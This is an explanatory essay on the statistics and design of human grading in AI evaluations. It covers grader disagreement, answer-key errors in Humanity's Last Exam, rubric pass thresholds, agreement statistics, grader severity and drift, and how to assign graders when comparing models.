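If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8%. With five graders, it falls to 0.9%. Shared errors remove much of this gain. If every grader misjudges the same 5% of responses and their remaining errors are independent, the error rate is 5.8% with three graders and 5.1% with five, and adding more graders can't bring it below 5%. If the graders share all their errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as one grader alone.

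When graders disagree about standards, a majority vote follows whichever standard is more common on the panel. With only three graders, replacing one can change which standard that is.

The third grader only has to mark the 36 disputed responses, because one more vote can't overturn a grade that A and B agree on. This saves 164 grades. The evaluator should mix in some undisputed responses, though, so the third grader can't assume every response is disputed.

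Using a senior adjudicator requires the same number of grades, but the final pass rate again depends on one person's standard. It would be 66% if the adjudicator had A's standard and 54% if the adjudicator had B's. Disputed responses make up 18% of the test, so if the share of them that adjudicators pass typically varies by 20 points from one adjudicator to another, the final pass rate varies by 3.6 points. Choosing senior people reduces this variation only if they agree with each other more than A and B do, which an evaluator would have to check.

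Discussion is the natural remedy when one grader knows something that another doesn't, as with the decades-old paper. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists. Their raters had already discussed the scales for 90 minutes, and longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. They also argue that adjudication requires a correct answer, and one of their psychiatrists doubted that there was one: "There's no blood test for a good response." Discussion also replaces two independent grades with one shared verdict, but an evaluator who records the original grades first can still measure how far the graders differed.

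Excluding disputed responses gives a result close to the average in the example, but it assumes that those responses would have passed at the same rate as the others. It also removes the responses that are hardest to judge, and it makes models harder to compare because graders will dispute different responses from each model.

Test designers can exclude disputed tasks before any model attempts them. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), OpenAI's test of 750 life-science tasks, required each review to rest on a verifiable correct answer or on at least 90% agreement among domain experts. This rule should make grading more consistent, but it also limits the pass rate to scientific work on which experts mostly agree. Graders are likely to disagree more about other work.

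### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The rule also matters when experts review an answer key. If the key is wrong, a correct response is marked as a fail, so an evaluation with fixed answers still depends on the people who checked them. In Humanity's Last Exam, question writers supplied the answers and the reasoning behind them. Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify that reasoning in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

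FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, then checked the biology and chemistry questions with human reviewers and its own AI tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse concluded about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published literature.

Phan and colleagues responded by reviewing a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves. They used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply to objections. Experts disputed about 18% of the answers under this method. The figure rose to 25% when the team flagged every question with at least one dissenting reviewer. The change of rule alone accounts for 7 points of the 11-point gap between the two teams' figures. The other 4 points could come from differences in the reviewers, the sample of questions or the idea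 of what makes an answer misleading.

Flagging a question after one objection catches more wrong answers than requiring a majority, but it also flags more sound questions, so neither rule is right in general. Suppose three reviewers judge independently and each mistakenly objects to 5% of sound questions. The single-objection rule would flag 14% of sound questions, while the majority rule would flag only 0.7%. If an answer is wrong and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing, at least one will notice 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice only half the time. A single objection is worth taking seriously when it rests on specialist knowledge, but that is also when a vote is most likely to overrule it. Letting authors reply can keep sound questions from being rejected by mistake, but the authors have a stake in the result.

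Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions under a more conservative rule. They accepted a question unchanged only if both the problem and the answer seemed correct and they saw no serious ambiguity. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) met this standard. They revised another 1,143 and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. A question could miss the standard because of an ambiguous statement, a formatting error, or the reviewers' lack of expertise to settle it, so the other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers.

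Across eight models, average accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Some of this increase may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models' attempts as evidence when they checked answers and proposed repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. Even so, the result suggests that errors in the answer key had caused correct responses to be marked wrong.

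### Where a rubric score becomes a pass

When a pass depends on a cut-off, graders can agree closely about the details of a response and still disagree about whether it passes. LifeSciBench tasks have an average of 25 rubric criteria, each worth a set number of points, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports both the average score and the pass rate, because a response can be useful without passing.

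The two measures can differ widely. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks, its average score was at least 50% while its pass rate was below 20%. Many of these responses deserved to fail because they missed a key constraint or left a calculation incomplete. But OpenAI notes that on tasks with exact answers, small differences in calculation or formatting can push a response below the threshold.

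Grader errors are more likely to change the result when a response is close to the cut-off. Suppose a task has 25 criteria worth one point each. The cut-off is then 17.5 points, so a response needs 18 to pass. Suppose also that the grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. This grader will wrongly fail a response that meets 22 criteria less than 0.5% of the time, but will wrongly fail one that meets exactly 18 criteria 48% of the time.

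A difference in severity has a more systematic effect. Suppose that 20 of 200 responses earn exactly 18 points from one grader, and that a stricter grader gives every response one point less. Each point is 1/25 of the total, so the average score falls by 4 percentage points, but the pass rate falls by 10 percentage points because all 20 of those responses now fail. If no response had earned exactly 18, the pass rate wouldn't have changed. A strict grader's effect on the pass rate therefore depends on how many responses lie at or just above the cut-off, which can't be determined from the pass rate.

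The choice of pass mark can matter more than the graders' training. The psychiatrists in the mental-health study gave scores, not passes, but a pass mark can be applied to their ratings for boundaries. With a pass mark of 3, psychiatrist A, whose ratings ranged from 3 to 5, would have passed all 360 responses, and psychiatrist C at most 28. With a pass mark of 2, A would still have passed all of them, and C at least 332.

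Liu and colleagues compared a sample of LifeSciBench's automated grades with experts' grades, checking both the scores and the pass-or-fail results. Checking both is sensible because two sets of scores can be strongly correlated and still put the same response on different sides of the pass mark. An evaluator who uses human graders can make both comparisons too, and can ask for a second grade on responses within a point or two of the pass mark. The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing any scores, because choosing it afterwards could raise or lower the pass rate even if the grades stay the same.

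## How far human graders disagree in published evaluations

In the crossed version of the example, graders A and B gave the same grade to 164 of the 200 responses, or 82%. Results in published studies range from matching scores on fewer than half of the answers to near-perfect correlation. However, the studies use different statistics, and part of the difference in their results comes from how the researchers counted agreement.

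### What a percentage of agreement counts

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement between expert graders was 71%. Three experts judged each piece of model work. They saw the request, its reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the model's work against a human professional's. A grader's score was 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if they preferred the human's. Agreement between two graders was one minus the difference between their scores, so opposite preferences counted as no agreement and a tie against a preference counted as half.

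The exact figure is 70.8%, so the share of cases in which two experts reached the same verdict could be anywhere from 41.6% to 70.8%. It would be 70.8% if every other pair of verdicts was opposite, and 41.6% if every other pair combined a tie with a preference, which counts as half agreement ($0.416 + 0.584 \times 0.5 = 0.708$). Two graders who tossed a coin between the model and the human would score 50% on this measure, and two who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56%, so the experts were less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

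This makes the automated grader look better than it should. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 points less than the experts agreed with each other. But if coin-tossing gives 50% agreement, the experts were only about 21 points above chance, and the automated grader's margin above chance was about a quarter smaller.

Judging which of two pieces of work is better is also different from judging whether one of them passes. Two experts can agree that a model's report is worse than the professional's but disagree about whether a client would accept it. If an evaluator counts a win or a tie as a pass, two graders fully agree when one records a tie and the other a win, but fully disagree when one records a tie and the other a loss. The 70.8% therefore can't be converted into a pass-or-fail figure without the underlying verdicts.

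*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting only identical scores as agreement. Two reviewers separately marked the same 57 three-question calculus quizzes using one rubric. Their scores matched on about 45% of the 171 answers and often differed by several levels. The answers were written by students, not an AI model. The researchers had also chosen these quizzes as a challenging set, so reviewers might agree more often on routine questions.

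Exact agreement is hard to reach on a scale with many steps. One of the study's rubrics is worth three points and allows half points, which gives seven possible scores. When only exact matches count as agreement, scores of 2.5 and 3 are as much a disagreement as scores of 0 and 3, even though 2.5 and 3 would both be passes with a pass mark of 2.

### Why an ICC depends on the responses

In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three experienced instructors independently marked 1,200 answers from second-year students, who had to write Linux commands. Each question was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. The intraclass correlation for a single grader was 0.949.

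The two figures could describe fairly similar grading, even though these instructors seem to have agreed far more than the calculus reviewers. Suppose two reviewers use the seven-step scale and spread their scores evenly over it. They match on 45% of answers, differ by half a point on 40% and differ by a full point on 15%. The variance of one reviewer's scores is 1.0. The average squared difference between the reviewers is $0.40 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.25$, and half of that, 0.125, is the error variance of one reviewer. The ICC is then $1 - 0.125/1.0 \approx 0.88$, even though the reviewers disagree on most answers. The calculus reviewers' actual ICC is probably lower, given how often they were several levels apart.

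The Linux answers also varied greatly in quality, which raises the ICC. On average, the instructors gave full marks to 557 answers and zero to 350, together three quarters of the total. With so many answers at the two ends of the scale, the differences between answers are much larger than the differences between instructors.

The same effect complicates the most detailed clinical study. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system and practising audiologists each held consultations with the same 58 simulated patients. Four audiologists, two to each transcript, rated the 116 transcripts on a 21-item rubric without knowing which came from the AI. For the overall score on a five-point scale, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average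 of two.

Half of those transcripts came from the AI, which scored 1.35 points higher on average. The published means and standard deviations imply that this gap accounts for about 60% of the variance in the transcripts' average scores. A pass rate for one model uses only that model's transcripts, so the gap would not add to the variance and the ICC would probably be much lower than 0.57.

One yes-or-no item in the rubric asked raters whether the consultation had escalated the case appropriately, for instance by referring the patient on. Two raters marked each of the 58 AI consultations, giving 91 "yes" marks (78.4%) and 25 "no" marks. Both raters marked "no" for only one consultation, so the other 23 "no" marks came from consultations that the other rater had marked "yes". The raters therefore disagreed on 23 of 58 consultations (40%), whereas two raters marking at random with the same pass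 rate would have disagreed on about 34%. For the human audiologists' consultations, the raters disagreed on 20 of 58 (34%), compared with about 50% for random marking.

So the same raters, using the same item, agreed more often than chance would predict on the humans' work but not on the AI's. The AI's pass rate on this item is 59% if both raters must pass a consultation and 98% if one is enough. This item is an extreme case among the seven yes-or-no items. The raters disagreed about only one AI consultation when judging whether the follow-up was appropriate, but this 98% agreement was easy to reach because they passed nearly all the consultations.

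### The published figures side by side

The table adds the psychiatrists' ratings from the mental-health study.

| Study | Material graded | Graders | Scale | Statistic | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Model and professional work on 220 tasks | 3 occupational experts per piece of model work | Prefer model, tie, prefer human | Agreement with half credit for a tie against a preference | 70.8% |
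| Yu and colleagues | 171 student answers in calculus | 2 reviewers | Points, with partial credit | Identical scores | About 45% |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | 1,200 student answers on Linux commands | 3 instructors | Points, with partial credit | ICC, one grader | 0.949 |
| Li and colleagues, overall score | 116 simulated audiology consultations | 4 audiologists, 2 per consultation | Average of items on a five-point scale | ICC, one grader | 0.57 |
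| Li and colleagues, escalation item | The same 116 consultations | The same audiologists | Yes or no | Identical marks, calculated from their results | 63% |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts | 3 psychiatrists | Eight five-point scales | ICC, one grader | 0.269 |

An evaluator can't rank these values, because the percentages include agreement by chance and the ICCs depend on the mix of responses. Kappa statistics correct for chance, but different versions give different values for the same marks. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.948 from a version that counts close marks as partial agreement. A version that counted only identical marks as agreement would penalize a small difference as heavily as a large one.

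Patwardhan and colleagues avoided kappa because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie in the middle. But weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close verdicts, is designed for ordered scores and would have shown how much of the 70.8% agreement could be expected by chance.

### Why some grading tasks produce more agreement

The Linux result is surely due in part to the fact that a command usually either works or doesn't, while a good consultation can take many forms. But in audiology, the ICC was almost the same for communication with the patient (0.53), which depends a lot on taste, as for diagnosis and management (0.54), where textbooks give firmer guidance. The two calculus reviewers also gave different scores to more than half of the quiz answers, even though calculus has right answers. Much of their disagreement may have been about how much credit to give an incomplete solution,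 which mathematics doesn't settle.

A more specific rubric should help graders agree on partial credit. The Linux instructors had refined their rubric over several terms, and for each question it listed accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake. The audiologists used written anchors for their scores and had one 60-minute session with three practice cases. Because the tasks also differed, comparing the two studies can't show how much the rubric contributed.

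Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues tested the effect of the rubric directly, but only with automated graders. Four AI models marked the same 1,200 answers with and without the instructors' rubric, and every model's marks were closer to the instructors' with it. GPT 5.2's ICC with the instructors, for example, rose from 0.779 to 0.847. GPT 5.2 also graded less severely with the rubric, failing 37.9% of students instead of 45.9%. A rubric might affect human graders less, because experienced instructors already know the usual mistakes.

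Graders can also disagree about whether a response meets a specific criterion. HealthBench is a test built on 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Multiple physicians validated a set of 34 criteria for critical behaviours such as emergency referrals. Their approval shows that they consider these criteria important, but two physicians who both want a response to recommend emergency care could still disagree about whether a hesitant sentence near the end does so.

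*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a UK AI Security Institute laboratory task that asked models for instructions to genetically modify a petunia. An automated grader judged 86% of the answers from o1-preview, a 2024 model, to be feasible. Human experts checked a small subset of the answers it had called feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. Many of these answers proposed a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), although the rubric required them to name a particular one. The experts applied that requirement more strictly than the automated grader did.

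Pencharz and colleagues suggest either dropping the requirement, if the experts decide it doesn't matter, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. Both changes should increase agreement, but the first would raise the pass rate and the second would lower it. The experts checked only answers that had already passed, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the automated grader was too strict.

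Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. The psychiatrists had the lowest ICC in the table, and the audiologists were all practising clinicians. Yu and colleagues drew their reviewers from a team of graduate students, undergraduates and advanced high-school students. Evaluators hire experts for tasks that call for judgement, so these results don't show that experts agree less than non-experts would on the same work. A fair test would need both groups to grade the same responses.

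Patwardhan and colleagues also found more agreement about less capable models, because experts could more easily tell their work from a professional's. Agreement measured on an old model may therefore overstate agreement on a better one, though experts should find it easy to agree again once a model's work is clearly superior to a professional's. Some of the agreement in GDPval may also come from experts recognizing the author. The researchers removed model names from the files, but the models had stylistic habits, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts who shared an attitude towards AI-written work could have agreed for that reason.

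### How far graders' own pass rates differ

For a pass rate, the difference between graders' totals matters more than how often they agree, and an agreement figure doesn't determine that difference. Two graders with 82% agreement could have identical pass rates or rates up to 18 percentage points apart.

Of the studies in the table, only the Linux study reports each grader's fail rate. The three instructors failed 43.7%, 44.8% and 39.1% of the students. These percentages would fit a class of 87, in which the instructors would have failed 38, 39 and 34 students. The most lenient instructor's pass rate was almost 6 percentage points higher than the strictest's, although the study's ICC was 0.949.

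The researchers' figures suggest a small systematic bias between the instructors, although the researchers see none. The average difference between instructors was 0.008 points per question, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.010, which excludes zero. Over 16 questions, this adds up to about 0.13 points on a final grade out of 10. That is enough to change some results when the average grade is 5.4 and the pass mark is 5.

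The effect on single answers is smaller. If only full marks counted as a pass, the instructors would have passed 45.8%, 45.8% and 47.6% of the 1,200 answers, a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the standard deviation of grader severity in the running example were 1 point instead of 8, two graders with 100 responses each would give a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as the binomial formula after rounding. With the standard deviation of about 3 points found in the instructors' pass rates for whole students, the standard error would be 4.1 points. Three graders give only a rough estimate of this spread, but the binomial interval may be nearly wide enough for short technical answers graded with a detailed rubric.

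The audiology ratings are much less reassuring. Li and colleagues publish each rater's average scores, labelling the raters R1 to R4.

| Rater | Average for AI | Average for humans | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 1.19 |
| R2 | 4.01 | 3.37 | 0.64 |
| R3 | 4.77 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| R4 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 1.38 |

Graders R1 and R4 differed by more than a point in their average scores for the AI's consultations. They rated different selections of cases, but this can't explain most of the gap. The AI averaged 4.48 in Chinese and 4.12 in English, so language would account for only about a third of the gap even if one grader had rated only Chinese consultations and the other only English ones. With a pass mark of 4, the AI's average score would pass comfortably under R1 and fail under R4.

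All four raters nevertheless preferred the AI. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI came out ahead in 107 of 115 pairs. A rater's severity affects both scores in a pair and so largely cancels, which makes the ranking more dependable than either average score. The size of the AI's lead is less certain, since it ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points across raters. R3, who gave the largest lead, rated only Chinese consultations, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether this rater was unusually severe or noticed more as a native speaker. They also developed the AI with the rubric that the raters used. If the rubric rewards habits that matter little to patients, all four raters would have favoured the AI for those habits.

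## Assigning graders to responses

The audiologists in Li and colleagues' study marked different sets of cases, so the results can't show exactly how much of the gap between raters was due to severity. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deciding who grades what before grading starts. These assignments also affect how much the pass rate depends on individual graders and whether a comparison between two models is fair.

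### Recruiting and training

Graders should come from the population whose judgement the pass rate is meant to describe. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. On the same dialogues, psychologists and communication experts marked an average of 2.06 techniques, while teachers, parents and adolescents marked 2.68, so neither group's figure could substitute for the other's. If an evaluator wants to know what practising biologists would accept, the graders should be practising biologists, preferably from several employers, since colleagues may share habits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose graders' qualifications and institutional affiliation, which helps readers judge how wide the pool was.

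Grader training should use responses that won't appear in the test. If graders discuss a test response, their later grades of it will partly reflect the discussion. Markiewicz and colleagues first trained their annotators on the definitions, then held a second session after 30 dialogues to clear up misunderstandings. They didn't use any dialogues as examples in that session, to avoid influencing particular judgements.

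### Randomising, hiding the model and keeping grades independent

In the running example, the evaluator could shuffle the 200 responses within each subject area and assign them alternately to graders A and B. Both would get a similar mix of subjects, and any remaining difference in difficulty would be due to chance. Each grader should also see the responses in random order, so that those graded when tired don't all come from one subject or one model.

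The mix of good and bad responses also matters, because people may apply a label more or less readily depending on how often it fits. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two co-authors judged whether uses of "rather than" in research papers were annoying. Their second batch came mostly from 2026 papers, but they included some uses from 2019 to keep the mix from becoming too one-sided.

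They also hid the source of each sentence, which was sensible because the team had started the study after finding the phrase annoying in papers they reviewed. Graders of AI models may have similar expectations about a famous model or their employer's own. They may still recognize a model by its style when its name is removed, so an evaluator can check whether the hiding worked by asking them afterwards to guess which model wrote a few responses.

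Graders should record their first grades without seeing anyone else's. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of how people and AI controllers coordinate, three raters checked labels without seeing each other's verdicts, but all of them saw the proposed label they were confirming or rejecting. Of their verdicts, 98.1% fell in one category. The labels may have been excellent, or the raters may have gone along with them. Including some deliberately wrong labels would have helped to show which explanation was right. An automated grader's verdict could sway human graders in the same way, so they shouldn't see it before giving their own grades.

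### Planting repeated responses

Evaluators can measure within-grader consistency by giving a grader the same response twice without saying so. Zamaraeva and colleagues included 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them and the other on 67, so about a fifth of the labels changed.

A grader should repeat a grade long after giving the first one, and one repeat per response is enough. In *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a study of contradictions in political statements, an error led participants to label 190 samples several times. The researchers analysed only the first two answers, since participants had most likely memorized their earlier answers by the third. They kept only the first answer in their dataset. A pass rate should likewise include only the first grade, so that repeated responses don't count twice.

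Repeats can also reveal drift if graders grade the responses early in the work and regrade them at the end. Suppose A regrades 40 early responses on the last day and changes 10 grades. If five changed from pass to fail and five from fail to pass, A is inconsistent but hasn't become stricter. If nine changed from pass to fail and only one the other way, A's standard has probably risen, since a grader with a steady standard would produce a split that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

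The evaluator should make this check for each grader separately. Markiewicz and colleagues gave each annotator the same 30 dialogues before and after the main work. The average number of techniques barely changed, from 2.43 to 2.42, because a rise among experts from 2.06 to 2.29 offset a fall among non-experts from 2.68 to 2.51. The annotators also became faster, going from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes per dialogue. Practice may explain these changes, but so may the second training session, held between the two rounds.

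A few repeats will catch only serious problems. If a grader changes 2 of 20 grades, the Wilson interval for how often that grader changes a grade runs from 3% to 30%.

### Split, crossed and overlapping designs

In the split version of the example, A passed 66 of 100 responses and B passed 54 of a different 100. The standard error of the 12-point gap comes from adding the two binomial variances:

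$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{100} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100}} \approx 0.069.$$

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −1.5 to 25.5 points. The interval includes zero, so A may simply have received better responses.

In the crossed version, A and B mark the same 200 responses, so A can't have received better ones. The difference between their grades is +1 on the 30 responses that only A passed, −1 on the 6 that only B passed and 0 on the other 164. The average difference is again 0.12. The average squared difference is $36/200 = 0.18$, so the variance is $0.18 - 0.12^2 = 0.1656$ and the standard error of the average is

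$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1656}{200}} \approx 0.029.$$

The interval now runs from 6.4 to 17.6 points, well clear of zero.

McNemar's test gives the same answer using only the 36 disagreements. If A and B were equally severe, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The expected number of passes by A alone would be 18, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36}/2 = 3$. The actual 30 is four standard deviations higher, and the test statistic is the square of that:

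$$\frac{(30-6)^2}{30+6} = 16.$$

Any value above 3.84, the square of 1.96, is significant at the 5% level. A value of 16 or more would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. When there are only a few disagreements, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as in the drift example with 10 changed grades.

Crossed grading needs 400 grades instead of 200, which is 200 more hours of expert time if each grade takes an hour. Split grading with an overlapping subset needs only 240 if both graders mark the same 40 responses and divide the other 160 equally. If they disagree on the shared responses at the same rate as before, the 40 pairs give a standard error of 6.4 points for the gap between their pass rates. The two separate groups of 80 give a standard error of 7.7 points, and weighting the two estimates by their precision reduces it to 4.9.

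| Design | Grades needed | Standard error of the A–B gap | Standard error of the pass rate | Agreement between graders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split | 200 | 6.9 | 6.6 | Can't be measured |
| Split, with 40 responses in common | 240 | 4.9 | 6.6 | Measured on 40 responses |
| Crossed | 400 | 2.9 | 6.5 | Measured on 200 responses |

The pass-rate column treats A and B as random members of a pool of graders whose severity has a standard deviation of 8 points. Crossed grading barely improves the figures in this column, because the study still has only two graders and doesn't show whether either is close to the average grader.

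For most evaluations, the overlapping design seems the best value because it shows whether graders disagree and leaves more of the budget for other responses or graders. The evaluator should choose the shared responses at random, since choosing difficult ones would make agreement look lower than it is. None of the three designs measures whether each grader is consistent, which requires having the same person grade the same response more than once.

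With more than two graders, the responses they share should link all of them, directly or through other graders. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used a linked design for ratings of English–German translations. Seven professional translators worked in overlapping groups of three: A, B and C marked one set of documents, B, C and D the next, and so on around the circle. For English–Chinese, one group of three marked half the documents and a different three marked the rest. If the two groups' average scores differed, the cause could have been either the raters or the documents.

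### More responses or more graders

An evaluator with a fixed number of grades can grade more responses, collect more grades per response, or divide the work among more people. The variance formula for shared graders gives the following standard errors for 400 grades, again with a severity of 8 points.

| How the evaluator uses 400 grades | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 graders, both marking the same 200 responses | 6.5 |
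| 2 graders, each marking a different 200 | 6.2 |
| 4 graders, each marking a different 100 | 4.7 |
| 8 graders, each marking a different 50 | 3.7 |

Adding graders again helps most, but each new one needs recruiting and training. If this costs as much as marking $t$ responses, the most precise estimate for a given budget has roughly

$$\frac{n}{G} = \sqrt{t \times \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}}$$

responses per grader, with $s$ again the standard deviation of severity. If training takes eight hours and grading takes one hour per response, the best workload in the example is about 17 responses each. A budget of 400 hours would pay for 16 such graders and give a standard error of about 3.6 points. If $s$ were only 1 point, the best workload would be about 140 responses. Since $s$ matters so much, it is worth estimating from a pilot or an earlier evaluation.

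Studies seem to conflict on whether each response should have several grades. Riley and colleagues simulated repeated studies by drawing from their translation ratings and checked how often two studies ranked the systems consistently. One rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also found that, for the same number of judgements, systems were better compared by giving each annotator different documents than by having annotators share them. But *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends more workers per item. It found that a common design, with three workers and 100 items, would usually miss differences smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

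Much of the conflict comes from what each study held fixed. Riley and colleagues held the total number of ratings fixed, so rating a document twice meant rating one fewer document. The 2020 recommendation is for larger studies overall, and extra ratings help if they don't replace anything else.

Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied the trade-off in a much larger simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; published in the AAAI proceedings in 2026). They used five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and two questions about job-related tweets. For each dataset, they simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as the human labels and another with 10% to 40% noise mixed in. They tried total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings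 per item, and looked for the smallest budget needed to distinguish the models at the 5% significance level.

Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They add that a total of about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the evaluator divides them well. The right division depends on the metric, as the results with 30% noise show.

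| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

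Accuracy uses only each item's most common label, so for most of the datasets it was better to rate more items once or twice each. Total variation compares the full spread of ratings, such as a 70–30 split over whether a comment is toxic. One rating can't reveal such a split, so total variation requires many ratings per item.

An ordinary pass rate is more like accuracy, because it averages over responses and doesn't require measuring how opinion divides on each one. The advice about ten raters therefore doesn't mean that ten people should grade every response, but it is relevant if the evaluator wants to report how contested individual responses were. The simulations also concern human labels used as an answer key, whereas graders in a pass-rate study mark the model's answers directly.

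A more important limit for assigning graders is that *Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as independent, so a simulated rater who is harsh on one item is no more likely to be harsh on the next. The simulation therefore can't show the benefit of dividing the work among more people. The researchers also say that they couldn't afford to collect new ratings to test their predictions.

In their May 2026 study of multi-level annotator modelling, Pandita and colleagues dropped the independence assumption. Some metrics then needed up to five times as many ratings and did best with more raters per item. For comparing models' average distance from the human label distribution, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. For accuracy on the toxicity data, one rating per item remained best.

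The exact numbers depend heavily on the simulation. For accuracy on the chatbot safety data, the best number of ratings per item was 1 in *Forest vs Tree* but 40 in the 2026 study, even when the later simulation drew new raters for every item. An evaluator would be unwise to copy either number. Pandita and colleagues point out that few public datasets keep identifiers showing who gave each rating. Saving the grader's identifier and the time with every grade takes almost no effort, and the evaluator can't calculate the effects of severity or drift without them.

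Sometimes each response needs a reliable score of its own, for example when developers want to study which responses failed. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, uses a pilot with 30 drawings to set the number of ratings per drawing. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' scores of the same drawing, the number needed for a reliability of 0.75 is $3(1-\rho)/\rho$, rounded up. With $\rho = 0.39$, a value from earlier human ratings of drawings, each drawing needs five ratings. This rule makes each drawing's score reliable, but it isn't designed to make the average over all drawings as precise as possible.

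### Comparing two models

Suppose A grades one model and B grades another that is just as good. A's leniency could easily give the first model 66% and the second 54%, for a lead of 12 points that comes entirely from the graders. More generally, if each model has one grader and severity has a standard deviation of 8 points, the graders alone add

$$\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2} \approx 11.3$$

points to the standard error of the difference. Sampling 200 responses from each model adds $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.9$ points, and together they give 12.3. Even a 20-point lead wouldn't be significant. With separate panels, each model would need six graders before the graders contributed less error than the sampling.

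Comparing two models takes much less grading when the same graders mark both, because a grader's leniency cancels out if it is equal towards both models. Grader A can mark both models' answers to the first 100 questions, and grader B can mark both models' answers to the rest. In Riley and colleagues' English–German data, giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the chance that a repeated study would confirm the first study's significant differences. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less.

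Having both models answer the same questions also removes some of the sampling error, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the results for each item, since two overall averages aren't enough to calculate the error of a paired comparison. Suppose one model passes 60% of 200 questions and the other passes 50%, with 40 questions that only the first passes and 20 that only the second does. The same calculation as for A and B gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the difference, compared with 4.9 if the models had answered unrelated questions.

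If each response needs a pass or a fail, graders should see the responses one at a time and in random order. An adequate response might look worse than it is right after an excellent one. When a new model arrives months later, the graders should mark its responses together with a random sample of the old model's, in case the graders or their standards have changed.

Using the same graders for two models cancels out the graders' severity only if it affects both models alike. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found a case in which it didn't. Eight AI models summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. In a conventional paired test across the sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a wider population, none did.

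The first test checks whether the same three raters would see the same difference on new sentences, and the second checks whether new raters would see it too. Only 5 of the 28 differences went in the same direction for all three raters. Claude-3-Haiku came first, fourth or last, depending on which rater the researchers left out. The raters disagreed partly because length affected their scores differently. An extra emoji raised one rater's score by about 0.33 points and had no clear effect on another's.

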